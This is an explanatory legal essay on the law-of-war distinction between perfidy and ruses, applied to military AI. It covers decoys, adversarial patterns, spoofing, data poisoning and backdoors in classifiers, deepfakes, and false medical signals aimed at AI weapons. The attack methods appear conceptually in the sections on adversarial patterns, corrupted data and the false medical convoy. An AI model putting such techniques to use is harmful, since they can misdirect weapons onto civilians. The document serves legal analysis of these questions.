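# Perfidy, Ruses of War and Deceptive Military AI

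## What deception does the law of war forbid, and what does it allow?

In the law of war, perfidy is a deception that invites an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief. A soldier who raises a white flag in order to shoot the enemies who come forward commits perfidy. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The same article permits ruses of war, which are deceptions that make no false claim to legal protection and break no other rule of the law of war. Examples include dummy tanks and false radio messages about troop movements.

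The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Under its central principle, distinction, fighters may attack enemy fighters and military objectives, but not civilians (unless they take a direct part in the fighting), medical staff or anyone hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, describes a bargain behind this principle, in which soldiers who wear a distinctive sign and carry their arms openly make themselves easier to attack, and in return an enemy who captures them may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war. Distinction also depends on soldiers holding fire when they see a white flag or a red cross, and a dishonest enemy can exploit that restraint.

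### From treachery to perfidy

Codes of war condemned treachery long before 1977. The Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its armies in 1863, accepted deception as a "just and necessary means of hostility" but allowed the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy. Article 23(b) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, still in force, forbids killing or wounding "treacherously" but does not define the word.

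Treachery in this older sense came from chivalry and covered breaches of good faith in general. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which drafted Additional Protocol I for the negotiating states, tried to keep some of that breadth in its 1972 draft, which counted any unlawful act that betrayed an enemy's confidence as perfidy. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* (Onishi, 2023) recounts that several states found this too vague. The final text covers only betrayals of confidence in legal protection. Sean Price, who has written on perfidy in cyberspace, defends the narrower wording, arguing that a bare ban on treachery would make the line between perfidy and ruses depend on subjective ideas of fairness, which no one could enforce.

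### The elements of Article 37

Article 37 defines perfidy as an act that invites an adversary's confidence that the law of war protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence". It prohibits only perfidy that results in death, injury or capture.

Perfidy requires an identifiable act, according to *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015). Raising a flag, lying still among the dead and sending a message all count as such acts. If a patrol mistakes a farmhouse for a clinic, and nobody did anything to encourage the mistake, there is no perfidy.

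Perfidy can lead a soldier to believe that she must spare someone else, as when she holds fire on a gunman in civilian clothes, or that she herself is safe, as when an enemy accepts her surrender and then shoots her. In both cases, the supposed protection must come from the law of war, not just from morality or another body of law, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online legal reference. Onishi reports that the negotiators rejected a reference to international law in general, partly because it might have brought in local agreements between the two sides. Breaking an ordinary ceasefire may therefore fall outside Article 37. This is less certain for a truce with a humanitarian purpose, because some such agreements themselves trigger protection under the law of war.

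Perfidy requires an intent to betray. Soldiers who honestly mean to surrender but panic and open fire minutes later presumably had no such intent when they raised their hands. The negotiating records suggest a stricter test, under which the deceiver must intend the betrayal as a means to kill, injure or capture. The negotiators did not want to prohibit a soldier from playing dead to save his own life. Henderson and colleagues point out that the text leaves open whether a court should judge intent from the deceiver's state of mind or from outward circumstances. The ICRC considered both in a paper included in the Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court's *Request from the Governments of Belgium, Costa Rica, Finland, Hungary* (1999). In its view, the act must objectively be of a kind to induce confidence in a specific legal protection, and the person must carry it out intending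 to mislead the enemy into relying on that protection.

The last element is that the deception must result in death, injury or capture. Article 37 does not cover a trick that leads only to the destruction of a building or a vehicle, and the Cyber Law Toolkit likewise excludes cyber operations whose effects stay inside computer networks. The deception must also be the proximate cause of the harm, which means the harm must follow from the false claim closely enough to be legally attributable to it.

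The treaty gives four examples of perfidy:

- feigning a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, or feigning surrender
- feigning incapacity through wounds or sickness
- feigning civilian, non-combatant status
- feigning protected status with signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations, or of neutral states and other states outside the conflict

Its examples of ruses are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The ICRC's online casebook fills these out with paint, nets, smoke and feints.

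Civilian status is the hardest of these examples to apply, because civilians wear no emblem. Price notes that a soldier may use camouflage to blend into a street or a wall, but may not pose as a civilian and hide in a crowd. Article 44 of the same treaty makes an allowance for guerrilla warfare. Where the nature of the fighting prevents an armed fighter from distinguishing himself from civilians, he does not commit perfidy merely by lacking a uniform, provided he carries his arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack.

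### Why the law singles out false claims to protection

The ICRC published its commentary on the treaty, Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, in 1987. Most of the people who wrote it had attended the negotiations as members of the ICRC's delegation. Citing paragraphs 1499 and 1500, Henderson and colleagues write that Article 37 accepts some deception as part of warfare but forbids killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy because it betrays the social order of war and will lead fighters to respect the law less. Ireland's delegate argued similarly during the negotiations that many of the treaty's articles would work only if combatants were willing to apply them, and that this willingness depended on each side's trust in the other's honesty.

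Price identifies two purposes behind this concern with trust. One is to keep a path to peace open, since no army will accept an offer of surrender if it expects a trap, and a war without surrender can end only in the annihilation of one side. The other, which Price ranks higher, is to assure soldiers that an enemy may not lawfully exploit their respect for civilians and the wounded. The Lieber Code illustrates the risk when that assurance fails, since it treated deception by flags of protection as a possible reason to stop respecting those flags.

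Article 37 prohibits perfidy only when it results in death, injury or capture, but its purpose is wider, since a false surrender that harms nobody also teaches soldiers to distrust the next white flag. In *Law-of-War Perfidy*, Watts (2014) calls a false claim to protection without these results "simple perfidy", and distinguishes it from the "prohibited perfidy" of Article 37. He also defines "grave perfidy", which requires both death or serious injury and the misuse of a protective sign. Critics argue that Article 37 defeats its own aim by not prohibiting simple perfidy.

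### Perfidy, improper use and ruses

Other rules close part of that gap. Articles 38 and 39 of Additional Protocol I forbid the improper use of particular signs, even if no one is harmed. Article 38 covers the flag of truce, the emblem of cultural property, and emblems such as the red cross and red crescent, which show that a person or object is protected from attack. It also bars any use of the United Nations emblem without that organisation's authority. Article 39 forbids all use of the flags, insignia and uniforms of neutral states in an armed conflict. It also forbids using the enemy's flags and uniforms during attacks, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. An army that captures an enemy tank must therefore remove the enemy's markings before driving it into battle, although Henderson and colleagues find no general duty to mark land vehicles.

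A deception in war can be unlawful as perfidious killing, injury or capture, or under another rule, chiefly the rule against improper use. A ruse is lawful because it breaks none of these rules. *Deception (Rules 57–65)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, likewise states that ruses are lawful as long as they infringe no rule of the law of war. Customary law consists of rules that bind states, even where no treaty applies, because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

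Some deceptions fit none of these classes. Suppose a soldier in civilian clothes walks past a checkpoint and blows up an empty bridge. Nobody dies, so Article 37 does not apply, and civilian clothes are not an emblem or a uniform under Articles 38 and 39. But the trick does not meet the treaty's definition of a ruse either, because it relied on a false claim to civilian protection. Onishi places such acts in a grey area and looks to the general principle of good faith to resolve them. Either way, under Article 44 the soldier can lose his right to be a prisoner of war if he is captured while failing to carry his arms openly.

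### The white flag and the surrender email

Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, uses the white flag that lures an enemy into the open as a standard example of perfidy. If a unit approaches under a white flag, opens fire when the enemy soldiers leave cover, and kills someone, every element is present: the unit showed the flag, the enemy believed that the law obliged him to hold fire, the unit planned to betray that belief, and the betrayal caused the death. The unit has also misused the flag of truce, which is a separate breach of Article 38. If every shot misses and the unit captures nobody, only the breach of Article 38 remains.

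Suppose the same unit sends a few soldiers forward under the flag solely to delay the enemy while the rest withdraw. Price regards this as perfidy by the treaty's definition, since it exploits a belief about legal protection, but the prohibition in Article 37 does not cover it because the trick does not kill, injure or capture anyone. It is still unlawful, because the ban on improper use of the flag is absolute and applies even when the aim is to save one's own troops.

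The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of international experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, gives the example of a surrender email. A military unit emails the enemy that it will surrender some days later at a named place, then ambushes the troops sent to accept the surrender. The experts treat this as a breach of the perfidy rule even if none of the ambushed troops had heard of the email, because it deceived a person with the authority to send them, and his decision led to their deaths. On this reading, "adversary" is broad enough that the person deceived and the person killed can be different people.

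Price agrees with the result but notes that the manual cites no authority for such a broad reading. Criminal provisions can be narrower. The American offence triable by military commission covers inviting the belief of one or more persons and using it to kill, injure or capture "such person or persons". The elements that the ICRC proposed, in a document of the Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court, similarly require the perpetrator to invite a combatant's confidence and then kill or injure "that combatant". Read literally, neither text would cover the ambushed troops. A state could then breach Article 37 by sending the email even though the individual who sent it had a defence to the criminal charge.

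If the unit sent the email only to gain time, Article 38 would be harder to apply, because an ordinary message displays no flag or emblem. Onishi describes a customary rule that might apply instead, which requires the warring parties to conduct their non-hostile communications in good faith.

### Limits and disputes

The treaties differ mainly on capture. Article 23(b) of the Hague Regulations covers killing and wounding, and Additional Protocol I added capture. States outside the protocol, including the United States and Israel, are bound by the Hague Regulations and customary law, so the ban on perfidious capture applies to them only if it has become customary. The ICRC holds that it has. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the US Department of Defense's manual limits the ban to killing and wounding and suggests that falsely claiming protection to capture an enemy may be lawful. Lawyers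 also disagree about which provision binds states that accept both treaties. Henderson and colleagues apply the two side by side, while Watts sees a strong case that the newer wording replaces the older.

The treaty rules for civil wars contain no ban on perfidy, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Tadić* case in 1995 that the ban applies in such wars as customary law. It relied on a Nigerian Supreme Court judgment about rebels who had operated in plain clothes. The ICRC's study of customary law reached the same conclusion, but Henderson and colleagues observe that the study found divergent state views and definitions rather than clear and consistent practice. They also recall that in 2008 the Colombian government used a white helicopter and a cover story about a humanitarian organisation to recover hostages from the FARC rebel group. The operation led to the capture of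 rebel leaders, so its legality under the perfidy rule depends on whether custom forbids perfidious capture in a civil war.

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes treacherous killing or wounding a war crime in both international and civil wars. A commentary by the Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, notes that the statute omits treacherous capture. The commentary found no international case law on the civil-war version of the crime, which applies only when the victim is a "combatant adversary". That phrase is awkward because the law of civil wars has no formal category of combatant. The ICRC's 1999 paper suggested that it means anyone who takes a direct part in the fighting.

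The perfidy rule largely does not cover failed attempts. A gunman who poses as a civilian, fires and misses endangers real civilians as much as one who hits, because the enemy will be quicker to shoot at people in civilian clothes. Corn therefore proposes that the law recognise attempted perfidy as a separate violation. The need is greatest in civil wars, where rebels have no claim to immunity from prosecution and so gain less by wearing a distinctive sign. The Rome Statute has a general provision on attempts, which, according to a Case Matrix Network commentary, covers a significant step towards completing a crime. A prosecutor could presumably use it against the gunman who missed, but his act would still not breach Article 37.

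Custom allows a warship to sail under a false flag, even a neutral one, provided that it lowers that flag and raises its own before it opens fire. The same trick would be unlawful on land. A warship may not pose as a hospital ship, a passenger vessel carrying civilians or a ship on a humanitarian mission, and it may not attack after sending a false distress signal. This distinction figured in decades of argument over HMAS *Sydney*, an Australian cruiser lost in 1941 after coming close to the disguised German raider *Kormoran*. Some writers insisted that only perfidy could explain the approach, perhaps a feigned surrender or a false medical emergency. In 2009 an Australian commission of inquiry reported no evidence for any of these theories.

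### Terms for military AI

Military AI adds new targets for deception. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, while a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides. Either may depend on a classifier, a program that assigns sensor data to a category such as "tank" or "ambulance". Spoofing means sending false signals or data so that a system misidentifies their source, or an object's identity or position. An adversarial input is a pattern designed to make a classifier err, and it often means nothing to a human. Onishi mentions researchers who manipulated an AI system into classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Article 37's definition of perfidy refers to an adversary's confidence and belief, and lawyers disagree over whether deceiving a machine can meet that definition.

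## Which ways of fooling a military AI are lawful ruses?

Most methods of fooling a military AI avoid this disagreement because they involve no claim to legal protection. The ruses listed in Article 37 are lawful whether they deceive a person or a machine. The *HPCR Manual*, an expert restatement of the law of air and missile warfare from Harvard University, also lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" as lawful ruses. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik (2024) finds that this phrase describes adversarial inputs very well. Such methods can still break other rules, mainly when they redirect a weapon towards civilians.

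### Physical and electronic decoys

A physical decoy copies the shape, heat or radar echo of a military object, and an electronic decoy copies its radio emissions. A sensor or classifier then reports a tank, a drone or a headquarters where none exists. Both kinds are ruses as long as the thing they imitate is military, since they invite attack rather than restraint. The same is true in computer networks. AI agents that defend a network can set up fake systems to delay and confuse intruders, sometimes without their designers having programmed the tactic, according to the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*

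Russia has used decoys on a large scale against Ukraine. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, writes that Russian strikes since 2024 have included the unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood respectively. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which focuses radar waves and reflects them towards their source. The lens gives a small, cheap drone a radar echo similar enough to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat it as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up 50 percent of the drones launched at Ukraine, but the share is about 40 percent in the headline of a report he links to from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform.

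A Russian decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Russia therefore gains whenever Ukraine fires one of these interceptors at a decoy, even though the decoy destroys nothing. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, and with its own long-range decoy, the Spectr.

The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* notes that Article 37 binds both Russia and Ukraine. The Russian decoys are ruses under it because a Ukrainian crew that fires at a Gerbera believes it faces a weapon, not that the law requires it to hold fire. The decoy remains a ruse even if the defenders run short of interceptors and an armed drone then kills someone.

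There is less evidence about how decoys affect AI. In January 2025 Maurin made a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a nearby trench. His side did not know whether it or the Russians held the trench. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check it. This shows only how people reacted, and Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also has a commercial interest in the idea, because he sells decoys through a company called Fog Defence. He suggests that a new decoy might fool a classifier at first, or at least use up its capacity, but that a system trained on confirmed examples would learn to label the fake.

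### Adversarial patterns as camouflage

Modern classifiers learn from examples rather than follow fixed rules, and they may rely on details that no person would notice. To make an adversarial pattern, a designer looks for a combination of colours and shapes that changes the classifier's output, then prints it on a patch, a banner or a uniform. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 percent certainty, even after they rotated it. Kwik points out that this method requires no access to the enemy's system, because the system's own camera picks up the pattern.

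An army could use the same method to hide its soldiers. Kwik imagines a fabric that stops the classifier in an enemy weapon from detecting infantry, though a human observer would still see soldiers in uniform. Like camouflage paint and netting, the fabric is a ruse because it makes the enemy overlook the soldiers without leading the enemy to think that the law protects them.

Lawyers disagree about whether it is lawful to use patterns that make an enemy's classifier give soldiers a protected label, such as "civilian", instead of no label. An army may not know which result its pattern produces, because it can test whether its soldiers escape attack but usually cannot see how the enemy's classifier labels them.

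### False position and identity signals

A spoofer can make a drone miscalculate its position by broadcasting fake satellite-navigation signals. Ships and aircraft also transmit their identity and location by radio, and a false transmission can make a vessel appear to be somewhere it is not. Kwik classes false information and electronic warfare as countermeasures that are generally ruses. Falsifying a position clearly fits that class, because it involves no false claim to legal protection.

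Whether a false identity is lawful depends on whose it is. A warship may transmit the identity of another warship as a ruse, but not that of a hospital ship. Henderson and colleagues apply a similar test to computer networks. They consider it perfidious to mark military websites or internet addresses as civilian if this contributes to killing or injuring an enemy. An army may still leave its networks unmarked or launch an attack through real civilian networks, but it may not use specially protected networks, such as a hospital's.

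### Corrupted data

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a system learns from. An army could leave altered images on public websites for enemy developers to collect, or corrupt the work of the people who label the training data. Kwik notes that the Pentagon has used online freelancers to label data for drone software. A system trained on the altered data might fail to recognise a certain type of tank.

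A backdoor gives the deceiver more control. The system works normally until it encounters a trigger the deceiver has chosen, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the fault. In one experiment, researchers trained a program that reads numbers to output "8" whenever a single extra pixel appeared in the corner of the image. If a fleet of weapons runs on the same model, one backdoor can affect all of them.

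False data can also mislead a system after its training. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that reliance on AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, with serious implications for civilians who also use data. They note that the US military uses Maven, a decision-support system, for tasks including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. An enemy who fed such a system false reports of troop movements would be spreading misinformation, which Article 37 expressly permits. Data poisoning that only makes a weapon less effective is also a ruse by default, although other rules can apply if it affects civilians.

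### Deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered to show something that did not happen. It may deceive a person directly or enter a decision-support system as a false report.

Suppose an army fakes a video of an enemy commander ordering a brigade to move, then ambushes the brigade on the road. This is a ruse, because the video deceives the soldiers about their orders but does not lead them to think that the law of war protects anyone. If the army instead fakes a video of its own unit surrendering, and the unit kills the soldiers who come to accept the surrender, this is perfidy, as in the case of the surrender email, because the army has falsely claimed legal protection.

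Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, agrees about the false surrender but suggests that fake orders could also be perfidious if they lead to the capture or killing of troops. This is hard to reconcile with Article 37, which requires a false claim to legal protection and not just a harmful lie. It is also hard to reconcile with another of Akkuş's examples, in which a state broadcasts false reports that a village has few men left and ambushes the soldiers who come to capture it. Akkuş concludes that the state could probably defend the broadcasts as a ruse, because the soldiers did not enter the village relying on legal protection. Soldiers who obey a fake order are not relying on legal protection either, so the same defence should apply to fake orders.

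Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a commander who receives a suspicious video must take feasible steps to verify a target before attacking it. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) argue in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* that tools for authenticating media affect what is feasible. They propose that a commander should be at least 95 percent sure that material is authentic before using force in a populated area, and 85 percent sure in an uninhabited one. These thresholds are not law. The tools can also fail, since a screen capture removes the signed record of a video's origin and known attacks can push the detection rate for hidden watermarks below 50 percent.

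### When fooling a weapon becomes an attack

A countermeasure that involves no perfidy can still get civilians killed. If an army causes an enemy gun turret to classify handbags as rifles, the turret may fire on shoppers at a market. Kwik asks which side is then responsible for protecting them.

Whether a deception is a lawful ruse depends on who carries out an attack, which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The attacker must aim only at lawful targets, take precautions to spare civilians and refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Normally the attacker is the side that uses the weapon, even if the enemy has misdirected it. During the Second World War, false British intelligence reports caused Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake, but the bombing was still a German attack.

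Lawyers increasingly accept that a cyber operation is an attack if it has violent effects. Kwik applies the same reasoning to countermeasures against AI that are not violent in themselves, such as a sticker or an altered dataset. He starts from the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, someone who interferes with an enemy weapon takes on the attacker's responsibilities if they direct it at a target of their choice, or intend it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If they merely foresee that it will become indiscriminate, they may breach duties of care, but the manual suggests that the weapon's user remains the attacker.

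Kwik would make the deceiver responsible in that last case too. The user of the weapon often cannot detect an adversarial pattern before it takes effect, and otherwise nobody might apply the rules that protect civilians. His proposal sorts countermeasures by what the deceiver is trying to achieve:

| Aim of the deceiver | Example | Is it the deceiver's attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the weapon fire on its own side | Poisoned data causes a drone to label its owner's tanks as hostile | Yes |
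| Make it fire on civilians | Patterned bags cause a turret to shoot villagers | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Make it waste its fire on anything else | A pattern causes a swarm to see tanks that are not there | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it less accurate | Tampered data causes errors of every kind | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it overlook a target | Patches hide soldiers from a classifier | Usually no |

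Whether harm is foreseeable depends on time and place. A pattern that makes weapons shoot at imaginary tanks is much more dangerous in a city than in an open field. Poisoning is less likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver may not know when, where or how the enemy will use the system, but a backdoor is more likely to count because the deceiver chooses when to trigger it.

William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, takes a narrower view of who counts as an attacker. He would not include someone who uses a "parry", his term for a countermeasure that deflects violence from its intended object without choosing a new one. Kwik agrees when the consequences are too uncertain to predict. But Kwik's test is what the deceiver could foresee, and not caring where the shots would land is no defence.

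Even a countermeasure that is not an attack has legal limits. The deceiver must take constant care to spare civilians, respect the basic rule of distinction and take precautions against the effects of attacks in areas he controls. He may not use a deceptive pattern when the weapon will obviously open fire on a crowded street. But he does not have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, because that rule applies only to attacks. The weapon's user must keep checking that the system is reliable, and cannot use the enemy's breach to excuse its own carelessness.

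Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a weapon detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on a roof and call off its strike. This resembles the use of human shields, which the law of war prohibits. His first instinct is that the ban does not apply, because the trick places no real civilian in danger, but he accepts that lawyers could argue either way.

### Military equipment that looks civilian

The decoys and patterns above mostly imitate or hide military objects, but an army can also disguise a weapon as an ordinary civilian object. In March 2015 the lawyers Rogier Bartels and Kevin Jon Heller debated whether killing an enemy with such a weapon is perfidy. They discussed the 2008 killing of Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus by a remotely detonated bomb mounted on a parked car. Both doubted that the law of war applied to that killing, but they examined how the perfidy rule would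 treat a similar one in wartime.

In Just Security's *Killing With Military Equipment Disguised as Civilian Objects is Perfidy*, Bartels argued that the car invited trust. Article 37 refers to protection under the law of war in general, and that law protects civilian objects as well as civilians. He saw no reason why soldiers who may not attack a checkpoint from an ambulance should be free to attack it from a family car. He also argued that such disguises endanger civilians. After insurgents in Iraq hid bombs in everyday objects, one American aviation commander described routinely attacking planters, rubbish piles and vehicles outside people's homes.

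In Just Security's *No, Disguising Military Equipment As Civilian Objects to Help Kill Isn’t Perfidy*, Heller replied that Bartels's theory would outlaw ambushes, camouflage and landmines, all of which armies may lawfully use. A uniformed soldier who fires from behind a school bus also benefits from the enemy's belief that the bus is harmless. Heller added cover and booby-traps to the list in a longer article, *Disguising a Military Object as a Civilian Object* (2015). He concluded that an army may make a military object look civilian unless the disguise imitates something with special legal protection, such as an ambulance.

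Bartels tried to distinguish ambushes in natural surroundings from those that exploit houses or cars. In Just Security's *Killing With Military Equipment Disguised as Civilian Objects is Perfidy, Part II*, he noted that armies count a damaged house as civilian harm but not damaged vegetation. Heller answered that the law treats the natural environment as a civilian object too.

Heller's position fits existing military practice better, but some of his examples resemble a car bomb more than others. A soldier in camouflage or behind a wall tries not to be seen, while the bomber needs the enemy to see the car and misjudge it. Booby-traps come closest, and the treaty that regulates them expressly leaves the perfidy rule in force. Bartels added that if such disguises are not perfidious under current law, they should be.

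The dispute matters for uncrewed vehicles, which can carry a weapon up to an enemy with no soldier on board to disguise. Suppose an uncrewed delivery van drives to a checkpoint and explodes, killing the guards. This is perfidy on Bartels's view and a ruse on Heller's. Both would call it perfidy if the van looked like an ambulance, and in either case their answers would be the same if the van had a driver.

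The rules on markings settle some other cases. Henderson and colleagues find that military aircraft, crewed or not, must carry visible national and military marks, although states may be starting to exempt unarmed drones too small for legible marks. Bartels holds that a combat drone must be marked as military and may not pose as a civilian aircraft. Land vehicles need no marks, so a plain uncrewed vehicle is lawful. But Henderson and colleagues think robots with a broadly human shape should wear a uniform or other distinctive sign to avoid endangering civilians. A drone that resembles a bird, or an underwater vehicle that resembles a fish, is closer to camouflage, because animals have no special protection under the law of war.

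*Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike* (Zagaris, 2026) reports that the United States used an aircraft painted to look civilian in a boat strike that killed eleven people on 2 September 2025. An analysis on Just Security rejects the US government's claim that the strike took place in an armed conflict, and finds it unlawful on other grounds. If there was no armed conflict, the law-of-war rule on perfidy did not apply.

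### Ukraine's drone launches from trucks

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks inside Russia. It had hidden the drones in wooden cabins that looked like ordinary cargo, and the trucks stopped at places such as petrol stations near four air bases. Pilots guided the drones at first, and AI took over when some lost their signal. The attack damaged or destroyed 41 military aircraft.

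Lawyers have discussed the operation in these terms, though not in depth. The Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025) finds that the bases and aircraft were lawful targets, and that the law of war gives armies surprising latitude to use civilian objects to fight. It acknowledges that some may see such uses as perfidy, but notes that many fall outside the rule and does not pursue the question. It also raises the possibility of human shielding, because the Russian truck drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying.

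If the drones harmed only aircraft and buildings, Article 37 did not prohibit the attack, whether Bartels or Heller is right. If they killed or injured Russian personnel, Bartels's argument could apply, since the trucks passed safely because they looked civilian. Ukraine could answer that the trucks only brought the drones within range, and that the drones then flew at the bases without civilian disguise. A court would have to decide whether the trucks' false appearance was a close enough cause of the deaths or injuries.

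## Is it perfidy if the deceived party, or the deceiver, is a machine?

Lawyers read Article 37 in two ways when a false claim to protection reaches only a machine. On the human-confidence reading, the claim is perfidy only if it deceives a human. On the functional reading, a false sign of protection is enough if it causes a machine to hold fire. When the deceiver is a machine, the main difficulty is intent, because an AI system can make a false claim to protection that no human planned.

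### The pacemaker case

The disagreement goes back to a hypothetical killing in the first edition of the Tallinn Manual (2013), reproduced in the Infosec Institute's *Jus in Cyber Bello*. Attackers write malware that falsely identifies itself as coming from a legitimate medical source. The enemy's computer network accepts it, and the malware disrupts the heartbeat of an enemy commander who has a pacemaker, causing a heart attack. Most of the Manual's experts thought this breached the perfidy rule because the attackers had betrayed the confidence of the enemy's computer system.

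The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) records a split among its experts on the same point. The majority held that confidence "encompasses that of a cyber system", while the minority held that it "presupposes human involvement". One precedent for the majority's view was Yurcik and Doss's *Internet Attacks* (2001), which called it perfidy to make enemy information systems identify American military targets as neutral, though it did not discuss whether the trick had to deceive a person.

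In *Scenario 15*, a worked example from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre, attackers kill the commander with an overdose from an insulin pump. Their malware poses as a medical provider with permission to set doses. Nobody on the commander's side makes any decision, so the killing is perfidy on the majority's view but not on the minority's. *Scenario 15* also finds no misuse of an emblem, since the malware displays none, so on the minority's view neither of the main rules on deception covers the killing.

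### The case for requiring a deceived human

Price sides with the minority and argues first from the wording of Article 37. On this reading, an "adversary" may be one soldier, a unit or a whole army, but not a tank or a computer. The article forbids killing or injuring the adversary, and nobody can kill or injure an object. "Confidence" means trust, which Price considers uniquely human, and a computer that processes information does not "believe" anything about legal protection. Even if it did, the decision would legally remain the commander's.

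The argument from the word "adversary" does not settle the pacemaker case, because the adversary who dies is human. The Tallinn experts also agreed that the person deceived and the person killed can be different people. It is harder to decide whether a computer's acceptance of a signal can count as the confidence of the side that uses the computer.

The criminal offences are clearer, because the American offence and the elements of the equivalent crime at the International Criminal Court both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". It would therefore be hard to convict someone under either for deceiving only a machine. But a criminal offence can be narrower than Article 37, as the surrender email showed.

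Price also argues that states should not extend the perfidy rule to machines, partly because existing rules are adequate. Armies must already respect the computer systems of medical units, and the rule of proportionality limits harm to civilians. The perfidy rule already covers the surrender email, which deceives a person. These rules do not protect soldiers whom an attacker kills by sending a machine a false medical signal. Price accepts this because soldiers are lawful targets anyway.

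Price's most practical objection is that camouflage and feigned civilian status are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. Cyberspace has no natural background, and private companies own more than 90 percent of its networks, so malware can usually hide only by resembling the civilian code around it. The negotiators of Article 37 faced a similar problem with clothing. The ICRC's draft listed disguising combatants in civilian clothes as perfidy, but the final text refers to feigning civilian status, because the earlier wording might have been used to punish fighters who were entitled to prisoner-of-war status. Price sees no way to draw that distinction for software, and he expects states to ignore a rule that would ban most of their cyber weapons.

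This is a good reason not to treat all disguised malware as perfidious. It applies much less to a false medical signal, because the sender specifically claims protection, and a military vehicle can hide without sending such a signal.

Price compares military computers to passwords. An army may use the enemy's passwords, because each side can guard and change its own. Flags and emblems need more legal protection, since they work only if they stay visible and constant. In his view, armies should secure their computers as they do their passwords, rather than rely on the perfidy rule to protect them.

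Price considers three counterarguments. He writes that the strongest is that the same trick can have the same result whether or not it fools a human. Suppose one pacemaker installs updates automatically and another asks its owner to approve each update on a phone. Malware disguised as an update kills both owners, but on Price's reading only the second killing is perfidious. If the malware first switches the second pacemaker to automatic updates, that killing is not perfidious either, although the owner has lost his only chance to detect the trick. Price admits that this seems arbitrary. He replies that perfidy is wrong because of the deception, not the death, and that killing a lawful target without deceiving anyone does not make people trust each other's messages less.

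Another counterargument is that the word "treacherously" in the Hague Regulations is broad enough to cover tricking a machine. Price answers that the word is too vague to settle the matter. When he wrote in 2020, states had not used cyber weapons in war enough for custom to clarify its meaning.

The last concerns a sticker that an autonomous weapon classifies as a red cross but humans cannot perceive as one. On Price's reading, neither rule currently covers it. If soldiers are allowed to wear such stickers, armies might stop using weapons that recognise protected people, or program them with weaker safeguards. Price suggests that states widen the rule on emblems to cover images meant to look like an emblem to a machine.

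### The false medical convoy

Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei defend the functional reading in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). In their opening scenario, an AI surveillance system detects a convoy at dusk. The vehicles transmit humanitarian identification codes, move like a medical evacuation and match entries in a register of protected units. The system classifies them as medical and recommends against attacking them, and a second system, which controls the weapons, withholds fire. Minutes later, the uncrewed vehicles release armed drones that kill or injure the defenders.

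The article defines AI-to-AI perfidy by four steps. One side deliberately imitates a sign of protection, designs the imitation to work on the enemy's recognition system, causes that system to hold back, and exploits the restraint to harm people. On this view, a machine relies on a sign if it treats a target as protected because of that sign. The machine need not have beliefs, because the perfidy rule exists to keep signs of protection reliable. This reading of "believe" is less natural than Price's and depends heavily on the rule's purpose.

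The main practical argument for treating the deception of a machine as perfidy is what White and colleagues call a compliance paradox. Weapons built to recognise and spare medical vehicles are easier to exploit than weapons that ignore medical signals, because an enemy can fake those signals. If the law allowed this deception, a careful army would have a reason to weaken its recognition systems, which would endanger real ambulances. The incentive grows with scale, because an enemy that finds one signal that works can copy it across a whole fleet.

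They also answer an argument, which they trace to Boothby, that AI may be harder to deceive because fear, stress and the sight of wounded people do not affect it. They reply that following rules consistently is a weakness, because an enemy can test the system until they know what makes it hold fire.

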